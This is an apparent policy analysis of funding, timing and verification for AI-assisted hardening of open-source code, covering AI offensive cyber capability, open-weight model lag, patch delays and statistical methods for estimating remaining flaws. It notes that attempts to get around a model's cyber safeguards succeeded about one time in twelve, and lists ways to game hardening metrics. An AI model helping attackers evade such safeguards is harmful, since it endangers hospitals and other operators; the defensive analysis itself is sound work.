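Patchlight would cost $2.4 billion, about 24 times as much as the Great Refactor. IFP proposes spending $100 million on finding and fixing flaws in the rest of 2025, $300 million in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027, plus $1 billion in grants for operators' tools. Companies would also donate AI use nominally worth $1 billion a year for five years. OpenAI has committed $1 billion and Anthropic has offered up to $135 million in credits, which together come to a little over a fifth of that $5 billion.

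IFP does not estimate the savings. It argues that the return would be very positive even if the money reduced the problem only slightly, and reports that cyber incidents in health care cost more than $15 billion in 2023. If losses continued at that level for three years, preventing about 5% of them would cover Patchlight's $2.4 billion cost. Patchlight would also protect other sectors, but stolen credentials would still cause many of the health care losses even if the code were secure.

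The proposed repair budget looks large compared with the known backlog. A security engineer on the Great Refactor's salary costs about $170 an hour with benefits. In the earlier example of an overloaded project, judging and repairing a flaw takes ten hours, which would cost $1,700. The leading systems in DARPA's contest used $1,600–3,300 of computing and AI for each accurate patch. A reviewed repair would therefore cost about $3,300–5,000, somewhat more than Bradley and Sastry's $3,000. By November 2026 Anthropic had about 37,000 unpatched flaws and unchecked candidates in its queue. Even if all of them were real and cost $5,000 each to repair, the total would be about $180 million, less than half of what IFP wanted to spend by the end of 2026.

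Hiring would be a tighter limit than money, because security engineers are already scarce. If non-profits spent half of the $1 billion for 2027 on security engineers, they would need about 1,600 engineers that year. Increasing spending more slowly would give the non-profits time to train people, and more searching would show how many flaws remain.

Most of the smaller proposals have no published budget, so they are hard to compare. Gottheimer's bill would authorise $20 million a year, almost exactly the Great Refactor's annual spending, but the money would buy AI services for operators.

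### What the budgets leave out

The largest cost missing from the Great Refactor's budget is upkeep after its grants to maintainers end. Even before then, the grants average $4,400 per library per year, which pays for less than four days of an engineer's time at the budget's rates. Bradley and Sastry would support only some projects, so a few would get more than that average and the rest would get nothing.

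Upkeep may not always add to costs, because the C libraries need maintenance too. If their maintainers switch to the Rust version, the work could even shrink. Vander Stoep reports that Google's engineers undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as in C++. But if a maintainer refuses to switch, someone has to maintain a second library for as long as people use it. Patchlight has less of this problem because it repairs the existing code, but its non-profits would also have to keep searching for new flaws as developers add them.

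The Great Refactor also budgets too little for outside review. Its $11,000 per library would pay one security engineer for about two weeks and leave nothing for bug bounties, whereas Zellic's auditors took about four months to examine uutils.

Translation errors would add to the cost. At the rate of Bun's 19 known regressions, translating 100 million lines would introduce about 3,500. Fixing them at $3,000 each would cost only about $11 million, but users would find many of them first. A hospital would have to pay for its own testing before installing a new library, and for any system failure a regression caused.

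The Great Refactor also relies on research that others fund. DARPA's award for ForCLift, the University of Wisconsin–Madison project, is by itself as large as the Great Refactor's five-year AI budget.

### A revised range

The next table recalculates the Great Refactor's cost for the full 100 million lines. In the lower case, tests do most of the checking and most maintainers adopt the Rust version. In the higher case, engineers read every line and no maintainers adopt it. Upkeep means a quarter of one engineer's time for each library whose original maintainers don't adopt the Rust version.

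| Item | Lower | Higher | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | $5 million | $31 million | 5 or 31 cents a line |
| Checking translations | $38 million | $152 million | Engineers read a quarter of the lines, or all of them |
| Outside audits | $12 million | $35 million | One or three months of a security engineer's time per library |
| Other staff, grants and administration | $67 million | $67 million | As budgeted |
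| Cost of the programme | $122 million | $285 million | |
| Ten years of upkeep | $105 million | $315 million | 150 or 450 libraries without their original maintainer |
| Total | $227 million | $600 million | |

The upkeep figures are the least certain, because nobody has maintained hundreds of AI-translated libraries and AI may do much of that maintenance by 2030. The higher case leaves out the extra managers and office space that more than 100 reviewers would need. Neither case includes the cost of users' own testing.

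At IBM's average cost per breach, the programme would have to prevent between 45 and 120 breaches to recover these costs. Preventing one flaw as expensive as Heartbleed would cover twice the lower total, or most of the higher one. The proposal can therefore be worth funding at several times its stated price, but the case for it depends on preventing a few disasters in widely shared code. The calculation behind the $2 billion figure is a poor way to show this because it multiplies a large number of flaws by an average loss.

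This also makes a target of 100 million lines harder to justify. In the higher case, translating, checking and auditing cost about $2.18 a line. After other staff, grants and administration, the original $98 million would cover about 14 million lines, or 65 libraries of median size. A quarter-time engineer for each library would cost about $4.5 million a year in total after the programme closed.

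## Is there enough time?

*Operation Patchlight*'s schedule ran from August 2025 to the end of 2027, and the Great Refactor's deadline is the end of 2029. Neither had announced funding by the autumn of 2026, so Patchlight has lost more than half of its scheduled time. If its three years of spending began in January 2027, they would end in December 2029, the Great Refactor's deadline.

Some AI models can already break into a well-protected test network without human help, and their developers restrict who may use them. Whether the proposals come in time depends mainly on how long those restrictions keep such models from attackers and how long repairs take to reach the computers that need them.

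### How fast are AI attackers improving?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete tasks of about 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and the institute could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

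The measure works least well for the newest models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The doubling time is more reliable, because leaving out any one of the earlier models moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over the three years from January 2027, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow 23-fold if it doubled every eight months and about 200-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI does not offer its curve as a forecast, and a good plan would work at either rate. Faster progress would also help defenders, who can use the same models to repair and translate code.

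AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into. Mythos Preview solved a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in six of ten attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That the range's own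 builders were so wrong within months is a reason not to rely on any forecast of when attackers will reach a given level.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security staff watched the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK business networks on their own.

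Zero Energy is also indirect evidence about a programme that hardens open-source code, because the models' goal was to take control of Windows machines and the test did not measure how much safer libraries would have slowed them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, is more direct evidence because its FrontierCyber tasks include finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither model solved any in the hardest group.

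By September 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety rules and a first for one of its models. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, a model reaches that level if it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a whole attack on a difficult target given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

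Criminals are already using less capable AI. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and AI made the work faster, cheaper and more persistent. In November an attack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the government has not identified the tools and is still investigating. The attacks on known weaknesses are a reason to install existing fixes before looking for new flaws.

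### How long does restricted access protect defenders?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it. Once such a model matches a restricted one, the restriction no longer keeps that capability from attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best restricted model from February, and about as well on cyber ranges as a restricted model from November 2025.

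Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Haigh cites a lag of four to six months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. The table adds AISI's two ranges to the dates of three restricted models.

| Restricted model | Date | Open equivalent after 4–7 months | Open equivalent after 6–10 months |
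|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August–November 2026 | October 2026–February 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January–April 2027 | March–July 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | March–June 2027 | May–September 2027 |

If the shorter lag is right, the protection around Mythos Preview had run out by the end of November, though that date may be too early. AISI measured the lag against models released up to February 2026, and warns that this measurement does not predict whether open models will match the jump in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models at writing exploits. The lag may therefore be longer for the most difficult attacks than for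 ordinary ones.

Other evidence suggests the protection is weaker than the table implies. AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly, and their safeguards hardly interfered. A long attack on a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the older restricted models. Attackers may also misuse a restricted model directly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in twelve still succeeded. OpenAI also monitors accounts, which should catch some of those. A government that trains its own models or steals someone else's does not have to wait for an open one.

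A reasonable guess is that restricting access to each new generation of models holds back ordinary criminals for six months to a year. Restriction alone would protect defenders until the Great Refactor's deadline only if open models trailed Mythos Preview by 44 months, more than four times the longest lag AISI has measured.

### From a finished fix to a protected machine

After a maintainer releases a fix for a library, the developers of each Linux distribution have to package it or copy it into their stable version. Manufacturers that build the library into their products have to test and issue their own updates. Finally, administrators have to install the update and restart the programs that use the library, because a running program keeps the old copy in memory.

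Patchlight puts this last stage at 491 days in hospitals. IFP does not say who measured this figure, what equipment it covers or when the count starts. It may come from a 2024 presentation on UPGRADE, an ARPA-H programme, which IFP's reading list recommends for statistics on cybersecurity in health care. Until somebody confirms the source, the figure suggests that hospital updates can take more than a year, but it may not be a precise average.

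Even as a rough figure, the average time a hospital device takes to get a fix is more than twice AISI's longest current estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. For the average device to have a fix installed by the end of April 2027, when an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra may exist, the fix had to be ready in December 2025. A fix finished on the last day of Patchlight's original schedule would reach that device in May 2029, and a Rust library finished at the Great Refactor's deadline would reach it in May 2031.

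Website operators install fixes much faster than operators of medical devices. Almost all the big encrypted websites had fixed Heartbleed within two months. A six-month head start is therefore long enough to help websites if maintainers can produce the fixes, but it would help medical devices only if somebody also shortened the delay before installation.

Attackers can act within a day, as they did with Heartbleed in 2014, and Haigh's official advice is now to patch vulnerabilities within hours. Neither shows how long a typical flaw goes unattacked, but AI is likely to shorten that time for open-source code, because a capable model can work out the flaw from the published fix. Anthropic's practice of withholding technical details for 45 days after a patch therefore protects users less than it appears to.

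### How Microsoft's 2030 goal became a deadline

On 20 December 2025, Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt wrote in a job advertisement for his team that his goal was to "eliminate every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030". The team would combine AI agents with software that maps how a large codebase fits together. He said the core of this system was already working at scale on tasks such as understanding code, but he did not claim that it was translating code at that scale.

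News headlines presented Hunt's personal goal, which he had posted in a job advertisement, as a company plan with a deadline. In his clarification four days later, Hunt said that he had only wanted to attract like-minded engineers to a research project, not to set a strategy for Windows or suggest that Rust was the end goal. The misreading was understandable, since his post named the whole company and a target year.

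*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* explains why this matters to organisations that have nothing to do with Microsoft. Van Deursen knows many board members in government and finance who would love to believe that AI will soon replace their old systems, and he fears that they will wait for it. He says they should start now by separating a system into parts that engineers can replace one at a time, learning what it is supposed to do, making its code more uniform, extending its tests, and arranging to run old and new versions side by side. This work makes a later translation easier and doesn't depend on when AI is ready.

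A hospital director who hears that the Great Refactor will deliver Rust libraries by 2030 may put off replacing or isolating old equipment, although nobody has yet funded the organisation that would write the libraries.

### Should defenders hurry, rewrite or isolate?

People who think time is running out want defenders to use the best models immediately. OpenAI, which sells the tools it recommends, argues that defenders have direct access to their own code and a head start over attackers who use open-weight models. The evidence on how far open-weight models lag supports the claim of a head start, but the advantage of access mostly disappears for open-source software, because attackers can read the same code. Defenders get a new head start whenever a company gives them a better model first. The head start is getting shorter, though, and maintainers already have a long queue of unrepaired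 flaws, so finding flaws faster would not by itself help them much.

Others expect AI to favour defenders in the end. At a 2025 conference, federal research leaders suggested that AI combined with formal methods could "nearly eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025). The reasoning is sound for code that changes slowly, because it has a limited number of flaws to remove. But defenders benefit only if flaws are fixed faster than new code introduces them and users install the fixes. Android's falling number of memory flaws shows that this can work for a company that controls its own software, but it does little to help a hospital that has to get through 2027 with equipment from 2015.

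Sceptics of rewriting point out that it is slow and expensive. Hamed Okhravi of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and his co-authors expect full adoption of memory-safe systems to take decades, according to MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point*, and would start with the most important systems. Wallach (2026), in a keynote at the security research conference NDSS, cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. AI has weakened the price objection, because even fully checked AI translation might cost only a few dollars a line. It has done much less to speed adoption. Ubuntu, for example, took 19 months to switch to Rust commands that already existed.

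Containment doesn't require rewriting any code. Haigh advises taking systems off the open internet where possible, monitoring them constantly, and disconnecting any that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. These measures cover more kinds of attack than safer code does. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of them, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, don't require a software flaw.

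Containment has weaknesses too. Zero Energy had a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automatic defences on its machines, and the Astra models still got through. Human monitoring might have stopped them, but AISI did not test it. Disconnecting a machine can also mean losing the service it provides. Even so, a finished Rust library would not help an old device whose manufacturer no longer issues updates, so isolation or replacement may be the only option.

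### What still pays if attackers are already capable?

The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned in November that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, more than a year before the Great Refactor's deadline. The table therefore gives rough judgements of which spending would still be worthwhile if capable attackers arrived tomorrow.

| Part of a programme | When it starts to protect people | Value against attackers who are already capable |
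|---|---|---|
| Isolating and monitoring exposed systems | As soon as an operator does it | High, including against flaws nobody has found |
| Help with installing existing patches | As each patch goes in | High, because recent AI-assisted attacks used known weaknesses |
| AI search and repair | After release and installation | High where users update quickly; a published fix can expose those who don't |
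| Rewriting or proving parsers that read untrusted data | Probably from 2028 | Lower at first, then lasting |
| Tests and fuzzing harnesses | Not directly | Moderate, because they speed up safe repairs and later translation |

Patchlight's Empower pillar, which would help administrators install updates, loses the least value from a late start. Its Fix pillar is worth more when the same funding also pays for installation. Neither pillar removes an attacker who is already inside a network. Someone who has stolen an administrator's password can keep using it after the vulnerable library is repaired, so an operator who patches late also has to look for signs of a break-in.

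Rewriting late is still better than not rewriting, because old libraries stay in use for a long time. Suppose a library remains in hospital equipment until 2040. If its Rust version is ready at the end of 2029 and takes another 491 days to install, the new version will protect patients for about two-thirds of the time between January 2027 and 2040. If an organisation instead finished its libraries at a steady pace over the three years from January 2027, the average one would be ready in mid-2028 and installed around November 2029. This is a reason to release each library as soon as it passes its checks and to begin with the most exposed, even if the full 100 million lines are never finished.

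Purchasing rules would help for even longer. Equipment that a hospital buys in 2029 may still be running in the 2040s, and asking for memory-safe software and guaranteed updates in the contract is much easier than replacing a library inside the device later. The General Services Administration could start rewriting its guidelines in 2027.

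## How could anyone tell that a codebase is hardened?

A hospital that asks for hardened software in a contract, or a government that pays for 100 million hardened lines, needs to check what it received. Lines converted and bugs fixed are the easiest to count, but both totals can grow while the software stays almost as easy to attack.

A rule-based translator could meet the Great Refactor's target by turning all 100 million lines into unsafe Rust, with hardly any gain in safety. Counting lines also gives equal weight to code that reads untrusted files and code that prints a help message.

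A large number of repairs may mean the code was bad, people searched it well, or both. The number also depends on what counts as one bug. In DARPA's contest, the organisers planted five flaws in the network program shadowsocks-libev by repeating one mistake in five places in a single function. Zhang and colleagues found that some systems could not tell the five apart, while others fixed all five with one patch. Some repairs also fail. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which did not fully remove the flaw.

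### Five better measures and how to cheat on them

A buyer mainly wants to know how many exploitable flaws remain and how hard they are to find. Five measures come closer to showing this, though an organisation could inflate its score on any of them.

| Measure | Definition | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Share of the code reachable by outside input that is in C, C++ or unsafe Rust, including the libraries it calls | Move the risky code into a C library and leave that library out of the count |
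| Harness coverage | Share of the branches reachable by outside input that the fuzzing harnesses run | Declare awkward branches unreachable, or run code without checking for errors |
| Proof coverage | Share of functions with a machine-checked proof of a stated property | Prove only easy functions, or a property too weak to matter |
| Installation | Share of the machines using a library that run the hardened version | Count downloads, or sample only machines that update automatically |
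| Attacker cost | Average cost for a strong AI attacker to find the next exploitable flaw | Hire a weak attacker, or end the test early |

Even with high harness coverage, fuzzing can miss flaws in the code it reaches. Zhang and colleagues describe a planted number overflow in the video decoder dav1d that the usual memory checker could not detect. Only one of the seven teams handled it. A flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once threw away valid proofs of it. In the Java library pdfbox, a shallow flaw kept halting the fuzzers before they could reach deeper ones. *Code-Augur* (2026), which describes a tool that combines AI agents with fuzzing, reports that fuzzing alone found a few fairly shallow flaws, while agents found many more by reading the code.

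The amount of reachable code is also uncertain, so a contract that demanded 95% coverage would have to say how to calculate the total. Fuzzing researchers estimate it with statistics that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to test whether those estimates are reliable.

A program's version number doesn't reliably show whether a fix is installed. The developers of FreeRDP, a program for controlling a remote Windows computer, fixed one flaw in version 3.23.0. According to Debian's *CVE 2026 26986*, the current stable release of that Linux distribution contains version 3.15.0 but has the fix, because Debian's developers copied it into the older code. The previous release still has the flaw. An inspector who looked only for version 3.23.0 would mark both releases as vulnerable.

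The cost to an attacker is the measure closest to what a buyer wants to know, and it works equally well for repaired C, translated Rust and proved code. That cost can be very low. *Revelio* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) describes a tool that uses cheap AI models to list possible memory flaws and stronger ones to write an input that triggers each flaw. In seven projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had fuzzed for five to eight years, the tool found 19 previously unknown memory flaws for about $300, or roughly $16 each. These were reproducible memory errors, not finished attacks, so an exploitable flaw would cost more.

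The result also depends heavily on the attacker's tools. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) compared scanners on 20 applications and found that the AI cost of finding one known vulnerability ranged from $0.47 to $21.92. The lowest and highest costs came from the same scanning tool with different OpenAI models. A claim about attacker cost therefore means little unless it names the model, the software around it and the budget.

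### Estimating from planted flaws

In error seeding, organisers plant flaws in a program and count how many of them a search misses. If the search finds real flaws as easily as planted ones, they can also estimate how many real flaws it missed.

The systems in DARPA's contest found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or six out of seven. By DARPA's count, they also found 18 real flaws. If they found real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, the code contained 18 ÷ (6/7) = 21 real flaws, and the systems missed three. Zhang and colleagues' count of 25 real flaws found would give a total of about 29, with four missed.

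The calculation assumes that the planted flaws resembled the real ones, but the planted ones may have been easier to find. Conventional fuzzers alone could find more than half of them, and nearly half were in batches of only 163 to 1,407 changed lines, which narrowed the search. If the systems found only one real flaw in ten, the 18 they found would mean there were 180 in all.

Later reports to curl, one of the contest's 24 projects, suggest that the estimate of three was much too low. By late May 2026 curl was confirming about one reported vulnerability a week. At that rate, curl alone would pass the estimate for all 24 projects within a month. Some of those flaws may have entered the code after the contest, but probably too few to explain the difference.

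### Estimating from two searches

Capture–recapture needs no planted flaws. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking and releasing some fish, then checking how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose that one team finds 40 flaws in a library, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found. If it also found half of all the flaws, the library would have 60. The two teams have found 50 different flaws, so ten would remain. In general, if two searches find *a* and *b* flaws with *m* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*.

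This works only if the searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose a library has 40 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 70% chance of finding, and 60 hard ones with a 5% chance. Two teams would each find about 31 flaws, and about 20 of those would be the same. The formula would give a total of about 48. The teams would have found 42 between them, so they would think six remained when there were 58.

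Flaws that neither team can find do not affect the estimate. If the library in the first example also had 500 flaws that both teams' tools always missed, the teams would still report 40, 30 and 20 and calculate 60.

AI searches have blind spots too. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of AI model and supporting software on a company's code, twice each. Together the searches found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best combination found about 160 of them (60.4%) in its two runs, and 14.3% of the flaws were each found by only one model.

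Their results make it possible to test the formula on pairs of runs by the same model. In each pair, between 35% and 83% of the flaws found were found by both runs. At 83%, the formula estimates a total less than 1% above what the pair found, and at 35% about 30% above. Even adding 30% to the best pair's 160 flaws gives only about 210, so on these figures no pair would have led to an estimate as high as the 265 flaws already confirmed.

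*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether less advanced models could rediscover vulnerabilities that an AI tool had found in projects such as OpenSSL and curl. They rediscovered most of them over several runs, and dividing the same number of runs among several models worked better than repeating one. The benchmark gave the models the files that contained the flaws, which made the task easier than searching a whole project.

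The estimate can also be too high if the two teams specialise in different kinds of flaw or describe the same flaw in different words, because few of their findings will match. Evaluators should therefore not rely on a low capture–recapture estimate to decide when to stop searching, but a high one is a good reason to continue once someone has checked for unmatched duplicates.

### When a search finds nothing

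Suppose an AI attacker tries *n* times to break a library and always fails. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves a 5% chance of this result is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 failures, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the attacker's success rate is at most about 3%.

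This limit implies a minimum cost to an attacker. If each attempt costs *c* dollars, the tester spends *nc*. An attacker who succeeds in at most 3/*n* of attempts should expect to pay at least *c* ÷ (3/*n*), or *nc*/3, for a success, which is only a third of what the tester spent. Outside testing on The Great Refactor's budget of $11,000 per library could therefore show at best that the next flaw costs an attacker about $3,700 to find.

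The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and as good as a real attacker's. A hundred runs of a model that always overlooks the same mistake are little better than one. How the tester chooses inputs matters as much. When Runtime Verification compared a C routine with its Rust version, a fuzzer found no remaining difference in 54,019 runs. By the rule, at most about one input in 18,000 would behave differently, but this applies only to inputs like the fuzzer's, and an attacker reads the code to build an input that triggers a flaw.

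Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, also measures the chance that the next input will do something new. In one example, after 100 hours of fuzzing, the chance of following a new path through the program was about 2 in 100 million, so a tester would expect to need another 50 million inputs to see one. That is a good reason to stop that fuzzer, but it doesn't show what a different tool would find.

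### What later searches found in FreeRDP

FreeRDP was in DARPA's contest, and Anthropic later searched it as part of Project Glasswing. The contest's organisers gave the systems three batches of changes to the program. Two contained a planted flaw, and the third, with about 20,600 changed lines, was included only so that the systems could look for real flaws. Zhang and colleagues list no real flaw that any system found in FreeRDP. Error seeding would therefore give an estimate of zero real flaws in total, because it multiplies the number found by a correction.

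Five months later, FreeRDP's *3.20.1 release* (2026) fixed nine vulnerabilities that one reviewer had found. Five days after that, FreeRDP's *3.21.0 release* (2026) fixed eight more found by the same person. According to a message on Openwall's security mailing list, there were another 12 by 9 February, and the same reviewer had found 11 of them through further fuzzing. The total was 29 in under four weeks. Some may have been in code that the contest did not include, and the contest's systems had looked only at changes to the program.

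By late May, Anthropic's dashboard listed FreeRDP among the projects with published fixes. AhnLab's *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)* tells users to install version 3.26.0 or later. On 26 August, FreeRDP's developers released version 3.31.0, which fixed 22 security issues. Atlas, an AI system built by the security firm Bynario, found five of them (Page, 2026, *FreeRDP <= 3.30.0*).

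Two of those five flaws existed only in versions 3.28.0 to 3.30.0, so no search of version 3.26.0 could have found them. The other three affected FreeRDP 3 from early on, so they were present during both the contest and Anthropic's search. Anthropic may have missed them, or found them and not yet reported them, since thousands of its findings were waiting for review.

The most serious of the older flaws was a logic error. When the server refused a client's proposed login method, it sent the refusal but kept the connection open, then treated its own refusal code as a choice of method. A client that ignored the refusal could use a method the administrator had disabled. A memory checker would not detect this, and a faithful Rust translation would have the same flaw. Bynario combined the flaw with two memory errors to run its own code on the server before logging in, although the full attack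 worked only with pre-release desktop software.

FreeRDP's flaws show no sign of running out, but that may be because searchers were using better tools and working harder. Lbath, Suri and colleagues call it an open question whether finding flaws eventually exhausts them. Earlier researchers saw no clear decline in the rate at which flaws were found in mature software, but did see one in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. Before a programme stops work on a library, it should check that the same amount of searching is turning up fewer new flaws.

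### Has anyone measured what AI scans leave behind?

There appears to be no published standard for how many flaws may remain in a codebase after an AI search, or for how to estimate that number. Lbath, Suri and colleagues rated AI systems by the share of their findings that proved correct, partly because nobody knows how many flaws a system misses in real software. They also found that proposed defences built on language models had been measured the least.

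*The History Is the Detector* (2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. It describes a scanner that turns past security patches into search rules and has an AI model judge the matches. The researchers ran the scanner ten times on an old copy of Pillow, a Python image library. Three runs found on average 75.8% of everything the ten runs found, and five runs found 85.7%. That copy of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that people later disclosed and fixed, but only five of them had reached the model as candidates, so more runs could not have found the other 16. Diminishing returns from repeated runs therefore don't show that a search is nearly complete.

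That scanner used a small model, and its rules did most of the filtering, so a leading model reading all the code might do much better. *PROBE* (2026) tested whether more general AI agents could find bugs that maintainers later fixed. Five runs of one model, Muse Spark 1.3, together found 26.7% of them. Many were probably ordinary bugs with no effect on security, and the agents also reported problems that the maintainers had not fixed, some of which may be real. Still, an evaluator can do what both studies did, which is to search an old version of a library without access to later patches and count how many of the flaws that people found afterwards turn up. The weakness of this method is that the model may have seen those patches in its training data.

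Repeated AI scans also agree most on findings that other tools can already produce. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), AI models scanned the same JavaScript code five times. Of the findings that matched those of a conventional scanner from the security company Snyk, 85% appeared in all five runs, compared with only 14% of the models' other findings. Some of those other findings may be false alarms, but they would also include any flaws that the models caught and the conventional scanner missed.

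*Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) examined code after repairs rather than after an AI scan. Functions that closely resembled vulnerable ones often still contained risky patterns, and several analysis tools flagged them. This finding supports searching for copies of a mistake whenever someone fixes it.

### When does a pass expire?

A library that passes a test has resisted certain attackers on a certain date. If the code later changes, the result no longer covers the changed parts, as with the two FreeRDP flaws that appeared in version 3.28.0. When a stronger model comes out, the result no longer holds for any of the library, because the 3/*n* limit applies only to the attackers who took part. A new tool built around an existing model can have the same effect. On 100 benchmark projects, Hou and colleagues' tool found 175 vulnerabilities with older Claude models, while Claude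 Code with the newer Opus 4.7 found 55 at a similar cost.

Three kinds of re-test would cover these cases. Before each release, the maintainers would search the changed lines and the code that depends on them, the kind of search where the contest's systems improved most on fuzzing. Whenever defenders get access to a clearly stronger model, they would search the whole library again within a month. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, so this would leave three to six months to write the repairs and get them installed. If six months passed without a release or a clearly stronger model, they would repeat the full search with new tools. Each full search should use several runs and more than one model.

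AI use would be a small part of the cost. Hou and colleagues spent about $42 per project, so one search for memory flaws in 450 libraries would cost about $19,000, and even at 50 times that price it would cost less than $1 million. People would still have to check the findings and repair the flaws, and a programme that budgets only for the first search will have nobody to do this work when the next model appears.

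### A completion test for one library

The compression library xz is a good subject for a specimen test because it is small and its output is easy to compare. Suppose an organisation has written a Rust version that C programs can use in place of the original. The judge would be the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranged the expert checks of the real flaws found in DARPA's contest. The government would pay OSTIF a fixed fee in advance, so its income would not depend on the result, and OSTIF could not use testers who had worked on the translation.

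The thresholds in the table are judgements, chosen to be demanding but affordable.

| Requirement | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Identical results for every xz-compressed package in Debian's archive, and no unexplained difference in a billion fuzzing runs | Public logs and inputs, which OSTIF reruns |
| Little unsafe code | None outside the wrapper that C programs call, and no C libraries underneath | Automatic count, and two reviewers' notes on every unsafe block |
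| Harness coverage | 95% of all branches, with a written reason for each one missed | Coverage report from runs with several kinds of error checker |
| Proof | For every input, the decompressor never halts on an error or overflows a number | Proof that OSTIF rechecks, with a list of its assumptions |
| Quality of the search | The searchers find all 30 flaws that OSTIF has secretly planted | Sealed list, which OSTIF opens afterwards |
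| Attacker cost | 60 attempts at $500 each, all unsuccessful | Complete records from two outside teams using different models |
| Honest releases | The published files match the public source code | Two separate builds that produce identical files |
| Installation | Default in the stable releases of Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, and on 80% of sampled machines a year later | Software inventories from a random sample of operators, including hospitals |

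By the 3/*n* rule, searchers who find all 30 planted flaws probably miss no more than 10% of flaws like those. For that estimate to be useful, OSTIF should plant the kinds of mistake that survive in Rust, such as logic errors, inputs that halt the program and errors in the wrapper. Someone who has not seen the searchers' tools should design at least half of the planted flaws.

Sixty failed attacks at $500 each would cost $30,000, nearly three times the Great Refactor's outside testing budget for each library. They would show that an attacker with the same tools should expect to spend at least $10,000 to find the next exploitable flaw. That is about 600 times what Hou and colleagues paid per memory flaw, although the two figures measure different things. The two teams should receive a large reward for any success, since a team with nothing to gain may not try hard.

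If an attack succeeds, the organisation would repair the flaw, search for the same mistake elsewhere in the library and start the 60 attempts again. If it instead kept counting after each repair until it reached 60 failed attacks, the result would prove much less. With one success in 60 attempts, the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success rises from 5% to about 8%.

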